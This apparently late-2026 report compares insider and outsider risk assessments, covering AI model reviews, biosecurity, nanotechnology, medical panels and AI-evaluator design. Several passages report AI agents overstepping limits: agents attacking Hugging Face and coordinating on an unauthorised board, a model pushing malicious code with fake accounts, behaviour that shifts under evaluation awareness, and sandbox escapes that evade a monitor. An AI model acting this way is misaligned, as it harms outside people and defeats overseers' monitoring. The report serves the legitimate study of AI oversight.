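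Neither international body is allowed to recommend restrictions, so the lack of such recommendations doesn't show that they consider the risks low. The 2025 edition reported the disagreement more openly than the 2009 panel had, even though Bengio, who ran the later panel, had signed the 2023 statement and might have been expected to be alarmist.

### Anthropic's ratings and METR's reviews

The panels assessed AI in general. Anthropic has also published assessments of its own models and let outsiders review them, so insiders and outsiders have judged the same evidence.

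In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that models might contribute to a catastrophe through misalignment, or acting in ways the developer did not intend. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR's reviewers are AI safety researchers, so they are outsiders to the company but not to the field.

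In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main concern was evaluation awareness, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than afterwards. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

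The next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) replied that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of the model's users that had a small sample and coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

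In both reviews, the outsiders accepted the insiders' conclusion but rejected part of the argument for it. That matters because a weak argument may lead to the right conclusion about one model and the wrong one about the next. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June and thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR's hardest tasks were no longer hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

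### Two incidents in July 2026

OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published separate accounts on 26 August of the July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The team, two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, had spent a total of six days working at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

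OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so outsiders who test only products about to be released would not have seen it.

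In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI responded that it now monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

The other incident happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

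Anthropic and AISI investigated separately and published on the same day, 23 October. Both had their own conduct to defend, since Anthropic had built the model and AISI had left the internet connection open. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations were better training and greater awareness of being tested, and the improvement would be reassuring only if it came from better training.

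AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats of an earlier test, Mythos 5's written reasoning often treated the people it was attacking as part of the simulation and gave invalid grounds for doing so. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers saw similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They advised evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

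Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" on 14 August, ten days after AISI first published details of the incident. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. By this point insiders and outsiders largely agreed about what they did not know. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes, which is close to the objection METR had made in March.

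According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its next model on 9 November in two forms (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is for the public, and Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations. Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

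Three weeks later AISI published the more worrying *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which drew on tests of a pre-release version. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported some of the figures and noted that this version had its safeguards switched off. The findings look contradictory until one compares the questions. (A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach.)

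| Assessor | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How great is the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment? | Low |
| Anthropic | How often does the model use files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox? | In 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5 |
| AISI | When told to escape from a simulated sandbox, and when it tries, how often does it succeed unnoticed? | 45% in the weakest sandbox, against less than 15% for earlier models |
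| AISI | How often does the model consider that it might be in an alignment test? | In 96% of cases |

Anthropic's 3.1% measures what the model tends to do. AISI tested its ability to escape a sandbox unnoticed by asking it to try, with a monitor that checked its actions but did not read its reasoning. The 45% success rate in the weakest sandbox excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs across the whole experiment. If the model refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

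Both organisations could be right, because a model may rarely misbehave and still be good at hiding it when it does. But a "low" rating depends partly on the assumption that somebody would notice misbehaviour, and AISI's results weaken that assumption. AISI still regarded monitoring as a core safeguard.

Evaluation awareness makes the 3.1% harder to interpret. Anthropic analysed the model's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure is lower than AISI's 96% partly because it excludes transcripts in which the model only considered that it might be in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) complained that the company had barely estimated the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the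 model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because good behaviour that results from suspecting a test is little evidence of how the model behaves otherwise.

### How fast AI speeds up AI research

The clearest disagreement was over AI that helps build better AI. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the company's measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that outside testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026), which did that testing, wrote that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the system card could easily think METR had endorsed more than it had.

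METR's later test of Mythos 5.2 also covered only AI research. METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate that research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

METR then examined Anthropic itself, with much greater access. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated that AI was speeding up the company's AI research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic's conclusion was defensible because the best estimate was just under a doubling, but the uncertainty extended well above that, and the conclusion was also convenient for the company.

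Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. Anthropic let METR share its own main conclusions freely but, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

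### Biology, where the developer was more cautious

Developers' classifications of biological risk were more alarming than the results of the best outside experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt biology tasks in a laboratory using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either.

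Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It treated Opus 5.5 as having the same ability and added extra safeguards to the public versions of both models.

The trial does not show that Anthropic was wrong. It used models more than a year older than those Anthropic assessed, and so few people in either group finished that it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested novices on hands-on laboratory work, while Anthropic was judging how much a model could contribute to a whole project. Anthropic also had reason to lean towards caution, because the many deaths that missing safeguards could contribute to are far worse than the annoyance unnecessary ones cause some biologists. But the trial is a useful check on the assumption that a model's knowledge of biology turns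 a beginner into a competent experimenter.

Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, and decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached that threshold. In one of its exercises, experts used the model on difficult biological problems, and no resulting plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

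Anthropic was not always as cautious in practice as it was in its written assessments. In its August risk report, it disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months from May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated this as more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which had received most of the press coverage.

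## Does composition predict conclusions? The panels compared with larger studies

The insider panels in the earlier sections did not call hazards unlikely more often than other panels did. They were more willing to let work continue without new restrictions, but there are too few panels to rule out chance. Studies of hundreds of scientists and doctors find that people judge work in their own field more favourably than others do. The difference is usually moderate, and it does not always change what a panel decides.

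### Fifteen panels

The table below covers 15 verdicts on whether something was dangerous or whether work on it should go ahead, with at most three from any one field. It leaves out the 2008 reviews of the American nanotechnology strategy, which judged a research plan, and the international AI panels that had no power to recommend restrictions.

The scores are this report's own, and "yes" always means a reassuring conclusion. A panel scores "yes" on controls only if it found the existing controls adequate. It scores "yes" in the last column if it was willing to let the work proceed without new restrictions, or if it proposed none.

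| Panel | Composition | Hazard unlikely | Present controls enough | No new restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Insider | No | No | No |
| Cambridge board, 1976 | Outsider | No | No | No |
| Royal Society on nanoparticles, 2004 | Mixed | No | No | No |
| Berkeley synthetic biologists, 2006 | Insider | No | No | No (disputed) |
| Royal Society on geoengineering, 2009 | Mixed | No | No | No |
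| AAAI on AI, 2009 | Insider | Yes | No | Yes |
| US bioethics commission, 2010 | Outsider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SPICE balloon panel, 2011 | Outsider | Yes | Yes | No |
| US biosecurity board, 2011 | Mixed | No | No | No |
| WHO bird flu meeting, February 2012 | Insider | No | No | Yes (disputed) |
| US biosecurity board, March 2012 | Mixed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stanford on AI, 2016 | Insider | Yes | No | Yes |
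| JASON on AI, 2017 | Outsider | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria group, 2024 | Mixed | No | No | No |
| EU scientific advisers on geoengineering, 2024 | Outsider | No | No | No |

Two of the five insider panels thought the hazard unlikely, as did four of the ten others, so the rates are identical. No insider panel was satisfied with existing controls. Only the last column leans the way a critic of insiders would expect:

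| | No new restrictions | New restrictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider panels | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Outsider and mixed panels | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, can show how easily chance would produce such a split. If membership made no difference, the five "insider" labels could be assigned at random among the 15 panels, which can be done in 3,003 ways. In 720 of these, three labels fall on the six panels that wanted no restrictions and two on the nine restrictive panels, as observed (20 ways to choose the three, times 36 ways to choose the two). Counting every split that is no more probable than this one gives 987 ways, and 987 ÷ 3,003 is 0.33. A split at least this unusual would therefore occur about one time in three even if membership were irrelevant.

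That result does not show that membership is irrelevant, because with so few panels the test could detect only a very large difference. Even if four of the five insider panels and only two of the ten others had reached a given conclusion, the p-value would be 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The value also depends on how one scores two of the insider panels. The Berkeley biologists wanted companies to screen DNA orders, but only voluntarily, so one could argue that they proposed no real restriction. The WHO meeting favoured publishing the bird flu papers in full but extended the pause on laboratory work, so one could argue that it did restrict the research. If neither panel counts as restrictive, the insiders score four out of five and the value falls to 0.12. If both do, the insiders score two out of five, hardly different from the others, and the value rises to 1.

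The choice of panels matters about as much. The result would be 0.13 if the test also included AAAI's 2025 panel, which proposed no restrictions, and three more geoengineering reviews that did propose restrictions (two by the American academies and one by polar scientists). The test also assumes that the panels are independent, but the two insider AI panels that reached reassuring conclusions shared five members, and the biosecurity board appears twice.

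### What else differed between the panels

The technology under review predicted restrictions better than panel membership did. None of the three AI panels, including the outsiders in JASON, proposed restrictions, while nine of the other 12 did. The same test gives this split a p-value of 0.04, but that overstates the evidence, because anyone who searches a table for a pattern before testing it will probably find one. The Royal Society's nanotechnology group is better evidence that the kind of hazard matters. The table scores its 14 members as restrictive based on their conclusions about nanoparticles, but would have scored them as reassuring based on their conclusions about grey goo.

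A panel's remit is hard to separate from its membership, because a sponsor who wants practical answers, as WHO did on bird flu, will tend to invite practitioners. The sponsor's interests explain less than expected, since research funders paid for or ran the 1975 Asilomar conference, the SPICE review and both sessions of the biosecurity board, and three of those four verdicts were restrictive. Timing clearly mattered in some cases. The biosecurity board changed its mind within months, and AAAI's insiders were far more worried in 2025 than in 2009, after AI had improved greatly.

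### Surveys of nanotechnology experts

A survey avoids many of these problems because everyone answers the same questions at about the same time. The idea that scientists who develop nanotechnology see less danger in it than those who study its effects came from a study Powell published in 2007, based on interviews with 20 scientists. According to Johansson and Boholm (2017), in *Scientists’ Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, most of the developers saw little or no new risk, while the toxicologists and public health scientists thought there might be some.

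Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Scientists versus Regulators*. In 2010 they surveyed American and Canadian developers, environmental health and safety scientists, and regulators, and received 404 usable responses.

| Group | Benefits greatly outweigh risks | Don't know | Men | Physical sciences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 61% | 11% | 89% | 85% |
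| Safety scientists | 44% | 16% | 60% | 14% |
| Regulators | 28% | 23% | 65% | 6% |

The developers were the most optimistic and the least likely to say they didn't know. This doesn't necessarily contradict MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the people who produce knowledge are among the least certain, because toxicologists produce most of the knowledge about whether the developers' materials are harmful.

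The groups agreed more than they appear to in the table. Most people in each group thought the benefits at least somewhat outweighed the risks, and all three groups ranked 14 uses of nanomaterials in a similar order of danger. On an index combining those 14 ratings, developers and regulators differed by a little under half a standard deviation. Group membership explained only about 4% of the variation in the index.

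Beaudrie and colleagues then checked whether the groups differed because of their jobs or because different kinds of people do those jobs. Once they allowed for sex, education and year of degree, the gap between developers and safety scientists was no longer statistically significant. The gap between developers and regulators disappeared when they also allowed for discipline and employer. People's general attitudes mattered much more, particularly their views on the risks of other technologies, such as nuclear power and pesticides.

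The gap still matters to someone choosing a panel. Most developers are physical scientists, so removing the effect of discipline removes much of what would make a panel of developers distinctive. But the effect of discipline suggests that their optimism comes largely from training and outlook, not just from having a stake. Only 16% of the developers replied to the survey, about half the rate of the other groups, so those who did may not have been typical.

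A European survey, *Great deeds or great risks?* (Bertoldo, Mays and colleagues, 2015), had similar results. It received replies from 163 of the 758 people invited. Researchers, regulators, administrators and policy officials did not differ significantly in how much risk or opportunity they saw, but views did differ by scientific background. Physicists and chemists mostly saw opportunities, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists tended to see both risks and opportunities. However, the invitations went mainly to a network for research on nanomaterial safety, so the survey probably missed many enthusiastic developers. Its "researcher" category also did not separate people who make nanomaterials from people who test them.

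Johansson spent two years in Swedish and American laboratories, interviewing 74 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists. Both groups had the same standards of safe conduct in the laboratory. But the nanoscientists played down the risks of their materials and spoke of them with an affection that a financial disclosure form would not record, while the toxicologists stressed how unpredictable the materials were.

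The three groups in the North American survey also judged whether existing controls were good enough. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2013), in *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies*, analysed the 254 respondents who said they lived in the United States. For 10 of the 14 uses, all three groups, including the insiders, disagreed on average that government agencies were ready to control the risks. Regulators were the most pessimistic, although they were judging their own agencies. They may have had the best view of what was missing, or they may have wanted bigger budgets.

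### Doctors rating the same patients

Medical researchers can compare panels more precisely because they can give different doctors the same cases. Many use the appropriateness method developed at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles. A panel, usually of nine, rates a procedure for hundreds of types of patient, from 1 (its risks far exceed its benefits) to 9 (the reverse). The members rate the cases privately, meet to discuss them, and rate them again. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* explains that organisers normally mix specialties so that none dominates.

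Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, re-examined a panel's ratings of surgery for swelling of the main artery in the abdomen. They compared the three vascular surgeons, who performed such operations, with the other six doctors. Across 782 types of patient, the surgeons' average rating for appropriateness was 5.1 and the others' was 4.5. For necessity, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. These differences remained in the final ratings, after the panel's discussion.

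*Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments of the Appropriateness* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001) offers some evidence that specialists favour the treatments they perform themselves, rather than surgeons simply being more optimistic about medicine in general. Its panel of 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists, from five European countries, rated two treatments for blocked heart arteries. Surgeons perform bypass operations, while cardiologists usually perform angioplasty, which opens the artery with a small balloon. The surgeons rated bypasses about 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than the cardiologists did, and rated angioplasty about 0.6 to 1.2 points lower.

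This was a pilot study of a single panel, but the pattern is common. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covered 22 studies comparing individuals within groups and 30 comparing whole groups. Doctors who performed a procedure tended to think it appropriate more often than doctors who did not. People were also more critical of performance standards that applied to themselves. Specialty was the only participant characteristic with a reasonably consistent effect.

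These doctors may favour their own procedures because they earn a living from them, because they have seen them work, or because people who believe in surgery become surgeons. The studies cannot separate these reasons. They also do not show whose ratings were right, because the surgeons may have known better than anyone how the operations turn out.

### From members' opinions to a panel's verdict

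Differences between panel members can grow or shrink when the panel combines their opinions into one decision, and averaging shrinks them. If Herrin and colleagues' nine doctors had simply averaged their scores, the three surgeons' 5.1 and the other six doctors' 4.5 would have produced (3 × 5.1 + 6 × 4.5) ÷ 9, or 4.7, only 0.2 points higher than without the surgeons. The average also hides the disagreement between the two groups. The researchers concluded that this disagreement explained why the mixed panel's ratings differed markedly from the recommendations of the surgeons' professional societies.

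Majority voting can widen the difference. Suppose organisers pick nine nanotechnology experts at random and ask whether the benefits greatly outweigh the risks, and each expert answers as people in the same group did in the 2010 survey.

| Panel of nine | Chance that a majority says the benefits greatly outweigh the risks |
|---|---|
| Nine developers | 75% |
| Nine safety scientists | 36% |
| Nine regulators | 8% |
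| Three of each | 36% |

The gap of 33 percentage points between individual developers and regulators grows to 67 points between their panels. This is an upper estimate, because real panels usually negotiate a text that everyone can sign. Organisers also don't pick members at random, and their choices could make the gap larger or smaller.

Discussion may also change people's minds, though perhaps not by much. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, studied 346 English clinicians in 20 groups. Half the groups contained only general practitioners (GPs) and half also included mental health professionals. The clinicians rated psychological treatments and antidepressants for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, the mental health professionals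 scored cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points higher than the GPs on a nine-point scale. Between the first and second rounds of rating, people typically moved about 30% of the way towards their group's middle rating, so most of the disagreement remained.

Yet mixing the groups had no significant overall effect on the ratings, and GPs in mixed groups rated much as other GPs did. This may be partly because the specialists liked some treatments more than the GPs did and others less, so the differences would largely cancel out in an overall comparison. Fewer than one in ten of the clinicians invited took part, and they may have been unusually willing to listen. An earlier analysis of the 16 groups that met in person found that GP-only groups agreed with the research evidence more often than mixed groups did, so adding a second profession does not guarantee a more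 accurate verdict.

Panels with the same composition also disagree. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three nine-member panels for each of two procedures, with the same mix of specialties on all three. Pairs of panels agreed on whether a hysterectomy was inappropriate in 70% to 88% of cases. Their kappa score, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.51, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers applied the panels' standards to real patients, the share of procedures that counted as inappropriate varied by 100%.

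The doctors rated detailed cases on a fixed scale, drawing on published research. Panels on mirror bacteria or superintelligent machines have had much less to guide them, so their verdicts probably vary even more by chance.

### Money and votes on drug committees

Financial interests are easier to count than loyalties. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs and records which members have ties to the companies concerned. Researchers therefore have thousands of votes to examine and an unusually clear definition of an insider.

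*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 2006) found only a weak link between some kinds of financial tie and how committee members voted. In 2024, one of its authors still called the relationship "small" in testimony for the consumer group CSPI. Excluding every member with a conflict would not have reversed the result of any meeting in the study, so the ties could influence some members without determining the committee's decision.

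In a larger study of FDA advisory committees, financial ties to one company seem to have mattered more than ties across the drug industry. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covered 1,379 members and 15,739 votes from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, members tied only to the company seeking approval had about one and a half times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with none.

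Neither study was an experiment. Companies may hire experts who already admire their drugs, in which case the opinion came before the money. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts influenced votes, with some studies finding no significant link.

The review found a much clearer pattern among public speakers at the meetings. Those with financial ties had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Mass General Brigham researchers found that across 161 meetings held from 2015 to 2023, 43% of public speakers reported a conflict. A committee without conflicts can therefore still hear a lot of testimony from people with a stake in the outcome, as Osterholm said of the biosecurity board. The outsiders on a committee may not be neutral either.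 *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that the FDA has paid less attention to the ties of patient and consumer representatives, some of whom belong to organisations that drug companies fund.

Financial interests can push conclusions in different directions. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Authors with ties to the food industry reached favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews, compared with four of nine by authors without such ties. The four unfavourable reviews by authors with industry ties all had funding from competitors of the sweetener makers. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* examined a Japanese panel writing guidelines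 for gout. On one question, five of the eight members with financial ties voted for the strongest recommendation against a drug treatment, compared with two of the 18 without ties. The numbers are small, so the difference may mean little, but it is a reason not to assume which way a member with financial ties will vote.

### Surveys on geoengineering and AI

Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend partly on where they expect the damage from warming to fall. Astrid Dannenberg and Sonja Zitzelsberger surveyed 723 climate negotiators and scientists for a study published in 2019. Those who expected severe damage worldwide were more opposed to geoengineering than those who were less pessimistic, but those who expected severe damage in their own country were more supportive. What panel members stand to lose from climate change is also an interest, though panels rarely ask them to declare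 it.

Whether AI researchers seem unworried about their field depends on whom they are compared with. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. The median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or to a similarly severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. In Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, the median answers to two questions about catastrophe were higher, at 20% and 30%. Only 44 people replied, and few would choose such work unless they already thought the risk was substantial.

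Outside forecasters were less worried than either group. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects, gave about 0.4%. This counts against the idea that insiders are generally the most reassuring. The specialists were also closer on at least one forecast that can now be checked. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which the median specialist had expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. This is weak evidence about who is right on extinction, but it suggests that people outside the field were slower to see how fast AI was improving.

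Compared with the public, however, AI experts look optimistic. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 American experts and 5,400 other adults, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. The two groups hardly differed on regulation, with 56% of the experts and 58% of the public more worried that the government would not go far enough than that it would go too far. Experts can like a technology and still think the controls on it are too weak, as the nanotechnology developers did.

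These surveys all predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. This should make it harder for a famous participant to sway the group. The participants included academics, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

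The experts were a broad group, and their average estimates gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%.

But the headline figures combine everyone's answers, so they cannot show whether academics, officials and corporate risk managers disagreed. People who volunteer for three rounds of questions about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The study counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so its percentages are not comparable with the estimates for human extinction.

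## How to compose and run a credible AI risk assessment

Changing the members would not have fixed every weak panel in the earlier cases. The biosecurity board that judged the bird flu papers had a broad membership but heard mostly from influenza specialists. So the credibility of an AI risk assessment also depends on who writes the questions, what evidence outsiders see and who can change the report.

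### Rules on balance and conflicts of interest

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of committees that advise the US federal government to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and suited to each committee's task. The Act also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members.

The balance rule is hard to enforce because the Act doesn't specify which points of view count. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected, by two votes to one, a complaint that a committee on microbes in food had no consumer advocates. One judge in the majority thought courts had no workable standard for judging balance. The President's science council of 2008 had few experts on health or the environment, even though it was subject to the Act.

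The National Academies, which run many of the government's scientific reviews, treat bias and conflict of interest separately. They define a bias as a strong viewpoint, usually held for intellectual reasons or out of loyalty to a group. A conflict of interest is a financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or create an unfair competitive advantage. People with strong views may serve if other members balance them, but people with a conflict may serve only if the Academies decide that the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it publicly. Since 1997, the law has required the Academies to publish the names of proposed members and invite comments. It also bars agencies from using the advice of an Academies committee that they managed or controlled.

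By these rules, an engineer who owns Anthropic shares has a conflict of interest when judging an Anthropic model. An academic who has argued for years that AI will escape human control has a bias, and the remedy is to appoint someone who has argued the opposite. An AI panel should exclude people with a direct stake and balance the outlooks of the rest, because the studies of expert opinion linked people's judgments to training and outlook as well as to money.

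None of these rules applies when a company invites an evaluator under a private contract, as in most outside assessments of AI models.

### Questions and members

A sponsor can get a reassuring report from almost any panel by asking a narrow question. The remit of Stanford's 2016 panel, for example, gave it little reason to discuss extreme risks. Assessors of an AI model should answer separately how likely serious harm is, whether the controls are good enough, and whether the company should restrict the model. A single overall rating would have left out one of the two findings in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

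Assessors should also be free to add questions and to publish any the company refused to let them examine. In 2009 the American nanotechnology office complained that its reviewers had gone beyond their remit by discussing money and accountability, but their comments on these subjects were among their most useful criticisms. The company should decide before the assessment what result would stop a release. The SPICE reviewers admitted that their criteria for the balloon test should have existed before the project began.

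OpenAI has kept much of this control for itself. In September, the company published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One of the principles gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

Somebody without a stake in the model should choose the panel's members. The nanotechnology programme paid for the harshest of the three reviews of its strategy, but the National Research Council picked the panel. An AI company has a legitimate reason to vet people who will see its trade secrets or its tests on biological weapons. To exclude someone, it should have to object to that particular person and state its grounds, and the organiser should publish the number of objections.

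The panel also needs people who study the harm, since people who build the technology are often poor judges of what happens after it escapes. Asilomar had too few experts on epidemics, whereas the mirror bacteria group included immunologists and ecologists. For AI, the equivalent experts depend on the hazard:

| Hazard | Who should sit on the panel |
|---|---|
| AI agents that hack companies | People who investigate break-ins and repair the damage |
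| Help with biological weapons | Laboratory biologists and public health specialists |
| Psychological harm to users | Psychiatrists and psychologists who treat such patients |
| Failure of monitoring and safeguards | Accident investigators and auditors |

One expert per subject is probably too few, because experienced reviewers of the same student biology projects disagreed widely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July. Unlike most AI developers, Hugging Face's staff know what an attack by AI agents looks like to its victims.

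### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded assessors ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. On 15 October the company announced that a team from METR had started. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

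Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand how tests can mislead, hold no shares in the company and be financially and operationally independent of it. Its evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture meets the last condition less clearly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI. Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

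In September, Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four assessors, each with a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

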